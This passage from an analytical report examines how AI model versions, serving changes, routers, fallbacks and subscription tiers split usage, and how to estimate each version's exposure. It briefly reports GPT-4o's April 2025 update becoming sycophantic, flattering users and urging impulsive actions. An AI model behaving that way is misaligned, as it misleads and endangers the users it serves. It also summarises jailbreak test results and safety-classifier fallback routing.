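Other tests use more requests but can compare providers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and compare the spread of the answers with that of an earlier batch. In trials on their own server, the system detected a new model, a different version, quantization and a change of serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

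In November 2025 they applied it to Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found no change at Moonshot's own endpoint. At the host DeepInfra, nearly every check triggered an alarm, which may mean that the provider was spreading requests across different types of machines all along. In December the system flagged a change at a third host, Parasail, although the model's name and published weights had stayed the same. Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

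Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test whether a reseller passes requests to the model the customer is paying for. They send the reseller five simple multiple-choice prompts 50 times each and compare the pattern of answers with that from a trusted endpoint. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced, and the test distinguished well between the 16 models in their trial. But the right model can fail the test if it runs with a different system prompt or decoding setting. The test also uses the developer's own endpoint as its reference, so it cannot show whether the developer is still serving the model it evaluated.

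### Changes that companies have explained

Statistical alarms seldom come with a cause. In a few cases the company itself has explained what it changed and when.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. By the next day it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours.

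The update was therefore in service for about four days. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million, which is an upper limit on the number affected. Use during those four days belongs in a separate record. Use before and after them can be combined only if OpenAI restored exactly the earlier configuration.

GPT-4o also changed in other ways without being renamed. Willison (2025) notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the ChatGPT version had received five major updates since its launch a year earlier. If the updates were evenly spaced, each configuration lasted about two months, similar to a DeepSeek release.

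xAI's chatbot Grok shows how quickly a change can happen at the system layer. Three times in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X received a version with a modified system prompt. xAI and one of its staff blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third, as Chauvin and colleagues recount. Nobody had to retrain the model to change its behaviour. A duty to disclose changes would have done little about the two blamed on employees, because a company cannot announce a change that it hasn't approved. A monitor on xAI's API would also have missed a prompt used only on X.

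### Serving faults in Claude

The quality of Claude's responses declined in the late summer of 2025, though Anthropic had not intended to change any model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run Claude.

The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

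The second fault, introduced on 25 August, made some servers occasionally produce tokens that did not belong in the answer, such as Thai characters in an English reply. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight. The third fault arose when a rewrite of the code that chooses each token exposed a hidden error in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's TPU chips. The error sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and removed the rewritten code from that model on 4 September. After users reported problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same error, Anthropic removed the code from that model on 12 September.

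The share affected depends heavily on whether one counts requests or users. Even in the worst hour, five requests in six went to the right servers, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) during the period had at least one message misrouted. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same one, so the messages were far from independent trials. The misrouting rate for Sonnet 4 also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of requests on AWS and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

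Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

An outside monitor would also have struggled to detect the routing fault. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at random, so a program that sent one request an hour would have encountered it on about one day in six, and one odd response among 24 would hardly move the daily average. Such monitors are poor at finding even a large change if it affects only a few requests, though they are good at finding a small change that affects every request.

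### Several records under one name

Each material change starts a new record, so one named version may have several short records. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for deciding which changes call for a new evaluation. If every change with a known effect counts as material, the records can become quite short, as in the case of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default effort, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. It restored the old default on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, and it fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited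 most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but it later ran a broader set of tests, and the instruction lowered results on one of them by 3%. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Two of the three changes divide Opus 4.6's 70 days as the newest Opus, from 5 February to 16 April, as follows.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Default effort | Memory bug present |
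|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February to 4 March | 27 | High | No |
| 4 March to 26 March | 22 | Medium | No |
| 26 March to 7 April | 12 | Medium | Yes |
| 7 April to 10 April | 3 | High | Yes |
| 10 April to 16 April | 6 | High | No |

Anthropic told users about the lower default in a dialog box, so a careful customer could have dated that change at the time. The bug gave no obvious sign, and even Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it.

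If people using Claude Code had completed N independent tasks without failure, spread evenly over the 70 days, those tasks would support a failure rate below 3/N when treated as one record. The longest period without a change contains only 39% of the tasks, so it supports a limit of about 7.8/N. Combining the first and last periods, which had the same settings in both respects, lowers the limit to about 6.4/N, provided that nothing else changed between them. These changes did not affect customers who called Opus 4.6 through the API, so the same 70 days could count as a single record for their use.

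## How routers and tiers divide the traffic

Developers who called Claude Opus 4.6 through the API chose the model themselves. In a chat app, a router, the component that picks a model for each request, may make that choice. Two people can ask the same question in the same app on the same day and get answers from different models because one of them pays for a subscription, has used up an allowance, or has attached a file that set off a safety classifier.

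### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model that answered most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this" as factors the router considered. The user's plan also mattered, because a mini version of each model took over once someone reached their usage limit. The card does not list server load, although a router could use that too.

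OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use, including when people switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. The mix of requests going to each model could therefore change while both models' weights stayed the same.

The split mattered because the reasoning model performed better than the fast model. OpenAI tested both with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) about non-violent crime. The reasoning model avoided unsafe output in 99.5% of cases and the fast model in 93.4%, so the fast model failed about 13 times as often. If the router had sent 7% of such prompts to the reasoning model, "GPT-5" would have failed on about 6.2% of them, compared with 1.7% if it had sent 80%.

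Users get limited information about these decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell people which model was active if they asked. Abraham and Bucknall found that no provider in their sample discloses in its API responses which route a request took.

The label in the app may not show which model answered, either. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from August 2026, a subscriber complained that the app displayed "5.6 Sol used" on answers that seemed to come from a mini model. Nobody has verified this, and it is hard to identify a model from the feel of its answers. According to a reply closing the thread, account activity can temporarily limit access to some models, even on a paid plan, but the reply gave no details of how that activity is checked.

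### Automatic switching since 2025

OpenAI has since removed most of the automatic switching between fast and reasoning models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the dates. (Go is a cheap subscription, Plus costs $20 a month, and Pro costs $100 or more.)

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, with automatic switching, becomes the default for logged-in users |
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking |
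| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI removes automatic switching for reasoning from the Free and Go plans |
| 17 March 2026 | On paid plans, Auto moves into a "Configure" menu |
| 10 June 2026 | Plus and Pro users decide in their settings whether Instant may switch to Medium thinking |
| 14 September 2026 | OpenAI retires switching from Instant to Thinking on Plus and Pro |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, by October 2026 asking ChatGPT to think harder no longer changed the thinking level on Plus and Pro plans. Business customers still had a setting that let ChatGPT think longer automatically. ChatGPT could also still switch models for safety.

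The December change affected the most people. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that hundreds of millions of users lost the router. OpenAI said it wanted to give people more choice. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, reports that the router had reduced the number of daily users, who preferred speed to better answers.

In August 2025, the month GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1% to 7% on the free plan, and from 7% to 24% on Plus. The news summary repeats the free-plan figures but spreads the rise over four months, although Altman had already reported it in August. His figures are shares of users, and the share of messages could be much lower. If 7% of free users each sent a tenth of their messages to a reasoning model, and wrote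 as much as everyone else, those messages would be only 0.7% of all free users' messages. After December, free users had to select reasoning themselves. If they behaved as they had before GPT-5, the share using it each day would have fallen back below 1%.

OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 on the day it removed the router. Free users' questions that the router would have sent to a reasoning model now went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Any difference between its failure rate and that of GPT-5.1 Instant could therefore have come from the change in questions as well as the change in model.

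### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI also began using the router for safety. If part of a conversation showed signs of acute distress, ChatGPT sent that part to a reasoning model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes the anger of paying users who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-5 but were switched to a more cautious model whenever a topic became emotionally or legally sensitive.

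On 3 October, OpenAI began routing distressed messages to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. It did so because it had updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress and, according to its *Model Release Notes*, the model now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did.

In the weeks before this change, the router kept many such conversations away from the fast model, GPT-5 Instant. The model's September traffic was therefore poor evidence of how it would treat people in distress in October, however many messages it handled. Better evidence had to come mainly from OpenAI's own tests.

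### Fallback in Claude

A fallback hands a request to a second model after the first is blocked, flagged or unavailable. Anthropic uses it for safety in its 2026 models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that look for restricted biology tasks and harmful output. When a classifier flags something, Opus 5 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic accepts that some legitimate requests go to a less capable model because it thinks misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic.

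For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic currently sends blocked requests in biology, chemistry and the life sciences to Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques to Opus 4.8. The checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory, search results and files, so a harmless question can go to Opus because of something on a web page that the user never saw.

Opus 5 and 5.5 also have fallback models, which can answer requests that classifiers flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that switching is on by default. If a user turns it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, lists one set of results as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". If the classifiers flagged any requests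 during those tests, part of the score comes from another model's answers.

Developers usually get more information than app users do. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that the API returns a blocked request as a refusal and identifies the classifier that blocked it. Developers can also have the API retry the request on Opus 4.8, and the response then shows that it was retried. A company that keeps this information can count Fable's and Opus's answers separately.

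The division of traffic between Fable 5 and Opus can change quickly. On 11 June 2026, two days after Fable 5's release, ClaudeDevs (2026) announced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that Anthropic was adjusting the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to flag fewer harmless requests. Each adjustment moves some borderline questions from Opus back to Fable. One user replied that after a fallback he had to switch back to Fable by hand. If this was generally true, Opus also received some of the ordinary messages that followed a flagged one.

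### Each model has its own operational profile

A router changes the kind of requests a model receives as well as their number. Let P(x) again be the operational profile of the whole service. Suppose the router sends request x to model B with probability r(x), and otherwise to model A. B's own profile is then

Q(x) = P(x) · r(x) / R, where R = Σ P(x) · r(x).

R is B's share of all requests. Q(x) is a conditional operational profile, which gives the frequency of each request among those that reach B. Replacing r(x) with 1 − r(x) and R with 1 − R gives A's profile.

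Suppose 1% of a million requests are hard, and the router sends B 90% of the hard requests and 5% of the rest.

| | Hard requests | Other requests | Total | Share that is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Model B | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 15.4% |
| Model A | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 | 0.11% |

B receives less than 6% of the traffic but nine times as many hard requests as A. If reviewers checked all of A's answers and found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 3.2 failures per million requests. A receives only 1,000 hard requests, so the limit for those would be 3 per thousand.

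Now suppose the provider switches the router off and sends every request to A. A's clean record is consistent with a failure rate of 3 per thousand hard requests. At that rate, A would produce 30 failures per million requests, more than nine times the limit its record seemed to support. The true figure could be even higher, because the router had misclassified the 1,000 hard requests in A's record as easy, and they may have been easier than the 9,000 it sent to B.

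Retuning the router affects B's record too. Suppose the provider saves money by sending B only 60% of hard requests and 1% of the others. B now gets 15,900 requests, of which 38% are hard. If it fails on 2% of hard requests and 0.1% of the rest, its overall failure rate rises from 0.39% to 0.82%, even though the model is unchanged. The share of A's requests that are hard almost quadruples, to 0.41%.

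A provider can correct much of the distortion from routing if it has recorded which requests were hard. It can calculate a failure rate for each difficulty group, then weight each rate by that group's new share of the traffic. This works only if requests within a group are similar enough, and outsiders can't do it if they don't know how the router divided the traffic or when its settings changed.

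### Plans, model sizes and effort settings

Subscription plans also divide the traffic, even where no router examines the request. The table shows which models answered in ChatGPT in November 2026, based mostly on a later edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Work is ChatGPT's agent for longer tasks.

| Where the request comes from | Model |
|---|---|
| Chat, Free and Go plans | GPT-5.6 Luna, or GPT-6 Luna |
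| Chat, Plus and higher plans, from Instant to Extra High thinking | GPT-6 Sol |
| The same plans, if the user has chosen GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Chat with GPT-6 at Pro effort, on Pro, Business and Enterprise plans | GPT-6 Astra |
| Work and Codex | The user's choice of several models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra |
| Voice | A GPT-Live model, which can call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions |

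The first row has two entries because OpenAI's pages list different models for free users. The 7 October release note lists GPT-6 Luna, but the help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna in November. Free users who wanted to report a failure could not have told from these pages which version had answered them.

Free and paying users may also ask for different things, so a model's record with one group may not hold for the other. In preliminary tests on live traffic, OpenAI found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5's fast model reduced sycophancy by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. That gap is small and may be due to chance.

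Small models often also serve as the fallback for people who have used up their allowance. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini as the model behind the "Thinking" option for Free and Go users, and as the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its requests therefore came both from Free and Go users who had chosen "Thinking" and from heavy users who had paid for a larger model, so an average failure rate for GPT-5.4 mini might not describe either group well.

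Users never deliberately choose some small models. GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, released in July 2026, never appeared in the model menu and took over only when users reached their limits on GPT-5.5 Instant. In August OpenAI announced that Free and Go users would move to GPT-5.6 Luna and get unlimited text chats. The mini model probably lost much of its traffic then, little more than a month after its release.

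Effort settings divide the use of a single model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes a slider, available to Plus and Pro users since August 2026, that sets how much thought goes into an answer. GPT-6 Sol now serves every setting from Instant to Extra High. The same weights can thus produce both a quick answer and a long deliberation, but a clean record at Extra High is weak evidence about Instant, where the model has less opportunity to catch its own mistakes. Users also choose the setting to suit the task, so the high settings receive harder requests, as model B did.

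What a setting does can also change. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster answers. It also shortened Extended by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. For those 25 days, people who had chosen Extended for harder questions got less thinking time than before.

### Apps, APIs and cloud hosts

The API gave developers direct access to GPT-5's reasoning model, so they could send it every request, easy or hard. In the app, it mostly received requests that the router or the user had selected for it. The same model thus had two operational profiles. OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, whereas many API requests use no browsing tools. An answer that relies on the model's memory can contain errors that a search would have prevented, so factual errors in the app and the API should be counted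 separately.

Cloud hosts divide the traffic further. In June 2026, Anthropic supported automatic fallback from Fable 5 only on its own API and on Claude Platform on AWS. Developers who used Fable 5 through another host had to handle blocked requests in their own code. The same blocked question might therefore count as answered on one platform and refused on another, even though Fable 5 behaved the same way on both.

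Hosts publish some of what a customer needs to know about these differences. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts on four criteria. Six met three of the criteria, and Fireworks met two. The main gaps were in disclosing quantization and changes made by the model's developer.

### Staged access

A new version often reaches different groups of users at different times, so its early record comes only from the groups that got it first. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Voice could use it from 9 September. On 29 September, Astra began to power "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, for some Pro and Business Premium users. By November, Plus subscribers could use Astra in Work and Codex, but not for ordinary chats at Pro effort.

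The total number of requests does not show these changes. Organisations with early access presumably gave Astra different work from what the average subscriber gave it, and an agent that runs unattended on its own cloud computer can fail in ways that a chat cannot. If Astra had completed a million tasks by the end of September and another million in October, the two sets of tasks might be quite different. OpenAI also added monitoring that can pause a conversation when an agent may have misread its instructions. This may stop some mistakes before they cause harm, and whoever keeps the record has to decide whether to count them.

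Other releases began with paying customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 to subscribers before free users, so a first week without failures would have provided little evidence about its reliability for free users. Even a year without failures would have provided no such evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released only to paid plans.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one set of weights with two levels of safeguards, as it had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For some kinds of failure, the two models' records can be combined. If Fable gives the wrong date for a battle, the error is also evidence about Mythos, as long as no classifier or fallback was involved and the system prompt and effort setting are comparable. The two can therefore share a failure rate for history questions, but not an overall rate, because Mythos's small group of partners will ask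 for a different mix of things.

Pooling the records can be badly misleading for failures that the extra safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose people make 1,000 independent requests for dangerous help with biology, and Fable's classifier blocks 99% of them, so only ten reach Fable's weights. If neither Fable nor the fallback model gives dangerous help, the rule of three supports an upper limit of 3 failures per thousand requests for the whole service, but not for Fable's weights alone.

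For the weights alone, N is 10. The shortcut 3/N is too rough when N is this small, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 26%. A partner using Mythos without that classifier could not get a tighter limit from this record. Even that limit assumes the ten requests were typical, and they might have got past the classifier because they looked harmless.

Mythos's record is better evidence about Fable than Fable's record is about Mythos. If Mythos handled all 1,000 requests safely, that would be good evidence that Fable would safely handle any similar request that slipped past its classifier. But it wouldn't show how often the classifier blocks legitimate biologists, or how well Opus 5 answers them.

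The simplest solution is to keep one record for each set of weights and another for each service. The record for the weights that Fable and Mythos share covers only the requests those weights answered, under either name. The record for Fable covers what its users received, including answers from Opus 5. If Opus 5 gives a wrong answer to a biologist using Fable, the failure counts against Opus 5's weights and against Fable as a service, but not against the shared weights.

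## Estimating the use one version receives

AI companies often publish the total use of their services, but almost never how much of it one version handled. An outsider can still estimate a version's exposure by multiplying each day's total use by the version's share of it, and then adding up the days:

E = Σ T(d) · s(d),

where T(d) is the number of messages the service receives on day d, s(d) is the share that the version answers, and the sum runs over every day the version is in service. The same formula works for tasks or tokens.

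If a failure can occur only in certain situations, the relevant count is the total multiplied by h, the share of the version's messages in which the failure could happen. Routers and subscription plans send different mixes of requests to different versions, so h may differ between two versions of the same service.

### How the share changes

A version's share of use usually rises in stages as the provider opens it to more people, then stays roughly level while it is the default. The share falls when the successor arrives, but a small amount of use continues for a long time, mostly from software that is still set to use the old version. The table shows this pattern with invented shares for a service that receives 3 billion messages a day.

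| Phase | Days | Average share | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged start | 10 | 15% | 4.5 billion |
| Established default | 50 | 45% | 67.5 billion |
| Switch to the successor | 14 | 10% | 4.2 billion |
| Tail | 300 | 0.1% | 0.9 billion |

The tail takes up 80% of this version's lifetime but contains only about 1% of its messages. A count that stopped when the successor arrived would miss about 7% of the total.

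Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October 2026, is an example of a restricted start. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that consumers can use it only on two paid plans, and that free accounts have had only the small Flash-Lite model since 9 October. Argon's share of the app's messages therefore can't exceed the share that paying subscribers send, which Google does not publish. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Free Press Journal) reports that, despite limited capacity, developer use in Argon's first week grew three and a half times faster than it had for Gemini 3.

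Google has also made a rare public statement about use by version. Its chief executive, Pichai, said in *Q4 earnings call* that Gemini 3 Pro had consistently processed three times as many daily tokens on average as Gemini 2.5 Pro since the newer model's launch. If he was comparing the two models over the same days, the older one still processed a quarter of their combined tokens. But he had just called Gemini 3 Pro's adoption the fastest in Google's history, so he may have been comparing each model's first weeks. In that case, we can't work out either model's share from his statement.

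### Total use of ChatGPT and Gemini

In mid-2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users and received 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's summary of *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* reports 1 billion messages a day in December 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI put the number above 3 billion, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report based on CNBC's coverage.

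OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer daily message total than the 3 billion of August 2025. Its *From asking to doing* (August 2026) says that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT but does not give a number of messages. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a software vendor's guide, still gives the older figure of 2.5 billion as the latest official one.

Daily messages in 2026 can be roughly estimated from the number of users. In mid-2025, ChatGPT users sent 3.6 to 4.3 messages a day per weekly user, depending on which total one uses. At the same rates, a billion weekly users would send 3.6 to 4.3 billion messages a day. The true figure could be higher, since people tend to send more messages the longer they have used ChatGPT, or lower, if they now take some of their questions elsewhere. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement company Comscore that ChatGPT's share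 of US prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore gave no panel sizes or margins of error for these estimates.

Google reports tokens instead of messages. Its monthly total across all products was 980 trillion tokens in July 2025 and more than 1,300 trillion by October, according to Google's *Q3 earnings call*. By spring 2026 the total had reached 3,200 trillion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

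Use of Google's models through its APIs has risen even faster. Rijo's quarterly figures rise from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) gave about 22 billion for the quarter before that. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API at its developer conference, and put the figure above 15 billion by the time it raised $122 billion in 2026.

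When traffic grows this fast, two versions with the same share of traffic and the same number of days in service can receive quite different amounts of use. Google's API traffic grew by about 40% in the third quarter of 2026, so a version that started a quarter later would have received about 40% more tokens.

### Why tokens are a poor count of uses

Token totals are a weaker guide to exposure than message totals. The Decoder argues that Google's 1.3 quadrillion tokens mostly reflect computing effort. A model that reasons at length before answering can use many times as many tokens on a question as one that answers at once, and an agent may reread the same file at every step. A service's token count can therefore rise steeply while the number of jobs people give it hardly changes.

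Tokens are also concentrated among a few heavy users. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Altman says the heaviest user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and someone elsewhere uses more. If an ordinary exchange takes 1,000 tokens, 100 billion tokens equal 100 million exchanges. But these all come from one person's projects, probably with many near-identical requests, so they are much weaker evidence about reliability than 100 million exchanges with different people.

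Use is similarly concentrated among Google's customers. Pichai said in July 2026 that nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. A version could process an enormous number of tokens and still have been used in only a few hundred companies' workflows.

### Shares by model on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers, publishes token counts for individual models. Its *AI Model Rankings* covers requests from "millions of developers" and shows how traffic shifts between models.

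Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in an early, undated edition of OpenRouter's rankings with 552 billion tokens, ahead of a free model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with 416 billion. In April 2026 another Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2-Pro, led with 4.65 trillion tokens a week, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied. OpenRouter was handling more than 20 trillion tokens a week by then, so the most popular model had less than a quarter of the traffic.

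A developer's share of use can also fall even if no model is retired. The investor Tunguz (2025) found that DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter dropped from nearly 80% in early 2025 to 40% later that year. In a later analysis, Tunguz reports that models from MiniMax and Kimi took the lead around the turn of the year, and that launches by Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek then changed the ranking again.

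For OpenAI's models, OpenRouter gave the following counts on 24 November 2026.

| Model | Listed on OpenRouter | Price per million input tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July | $0.20 | 2.95 trillion |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September | $10 | 375 billion |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2 | 290 billion |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.10 | 8.21 trillion |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | 4.47 trillion |

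Astra, the flagship, processed less than a twentieth as many tokens as GPT-6 Luna, which costs a hundredth as much. GPT-5.6 Luna processed more than a third as many as its successor, GPT-6 Luna. If the counts cover only recent weeks, the older model remained in heavy use after its successor's release, but if they run from each model's launch, much of that use came before GPT-6 Luna existed.

The rows don't quite correspond to sets of weights either. OpenRouter separately counts GPT-6 Luna's slower "Pro" mode, its discounted batch jobs and a special classification service. Adding them brings the total for the same weights to about 9.1 trillion tokens. Another 130 billion went through an alias that always redirects to the newest Luna model.

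OpenRouter's users are not typical of the public. Programming made up 60% of the use of Anthropic's models there in November 2025, according to Tunguz. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a relatively small share of ChatGPT use, while practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. OpenRouter is also small compared with the developers' own services. It processed 20 trillion tokens a week in April 2026, or about 2 billion a minute, which is an eighth of the rate for Google's APIs alone in the first quarter.

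A model's share of use on OpenRouter can be a poor guide to its share elsewhere. OpenRouter listed GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol, at the same price, and the newer model processed 15 times as many tokens there. Yet in November, GPT-6 Sol still answered ordinary chats on ChatGPT's Plus and higher plans. Applying OpenRouter's shares to ChatGPT would have wrongly suggested that hardly anyone used GPT-6 Sol.

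### The tail of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o then, but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said the vast majority of use had already moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on any given day.

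The 0.1% is a share of users, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune*. A blog post, *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), changes this to 0.1% of "daily traffic". The two shares would be equal only if the people who chose GPT-4o sent it as many messages, on average, as ChatGPT users sent to all of its models.

OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.1% is about 800,000 people. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the people who open ChatGPT on a given day, the number is smaller, perhaps 400,000 if half of weekly users come on any one day. If each person sent GPT-4o ten messages a day, the model received between 4 and 8 million messages a day, or between 0.8 and 1.5 billion over the 190 days from the launch of GPT-5 to the retirement. The real total was probably higher, because GPT-4o likely had more users in the first months than at the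 end.

The 800 million includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, so its share among paying users was well above 0.1%. If one user in twenty paid, it was 2%. OpenAI wrote that the people who wanted GPT-4o back used it for things like coming up with creative ideas and preferred its conversational style and warmth. Someone studying emotional dependence on chatbots might therefore find more relevant conversations among these users than their number suggests.

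The 0.1% figure covers only ChatGPT. GPT-4o stayed available through the API, where OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April 2026 in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. After the retirement, existing conversations continued on newer models. A provider can end a model's remaining use in an app for everyone on the same day, whereas API use shrinks gradually.

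### An illustrative estimate

These figures are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly a large total can shrink. A service receives 3 billion messages a day. One version is its default for 60 days with an average share of 40%, as in the first two rows of the table of phases. A specialist model on the same service has a share of 0.5%. One message in 100,000 concerns a hazard of interest, such as a request for advice during a medical emergency. The provider makes one material change to each configuration halfway through.

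| | Popular default | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in 60 days | 72 billion | 900 million |
| Messages concerning the hazard | 720,000 | 9,000 |
| The same, for each configuration | 360,000 | 4,500 |

The timing of the change also affects how much use each configuration receives. If the provider changed the default's configuration on day 50 instead of day 30, the old configuration would have received about 600,000 relevant messages and the new one only 120,000, although people are now using the new one.

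The two models probably don't encounter the hazard equally often. If the specialist model is meant for doctors, one message in 1,000 might concern an emergency. It would then receive 900,000 relevant messages, more than the default model receives with 80 times the traffic.

The frequency of some kinds of request is known. OpenAI reported that 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide in 2026 involved making, analysing or finding images and other media. At that rate, the default model would receive 5.6 billion such messages in 60 days, though separate image models might do part of the work.

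### Low and high estimates for GPT-5.2 Instant

GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast chat model OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, is a good candidate for an estimate because OpenAI's January announcement gives some idea of its share. The ranges below are still partly guesswork.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days as the default | 61 | 82 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT messages a day | 2.5 billion | 5 billion | 2.0 |
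| Average share of messages | 30% | 85% | 2.8 |
| Messages to the version | 46 billion | 349 billion | 7.6 |

The high day count ends on 3 March 2026, when GPT-5.3's chat model was released. The low count ends on 10 February, the date Microsoft lists for the second GPT-5.2 chat version, because ChatGPT may also have changed models then.

The low estimate of daily messages is the mid-2025 count. The high estimate allows for growth to about 900 million weekly users and heavier use by each user.

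The share is the hardest input to estimate. The "vast majority" of use that had moved to GPT-5.2 includes its Thinking and Pro models as well as Instant. Free users got Instant by default, which suggests its share was high. But after free users reached their limits, a mini model may have answered many of their messages, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many.

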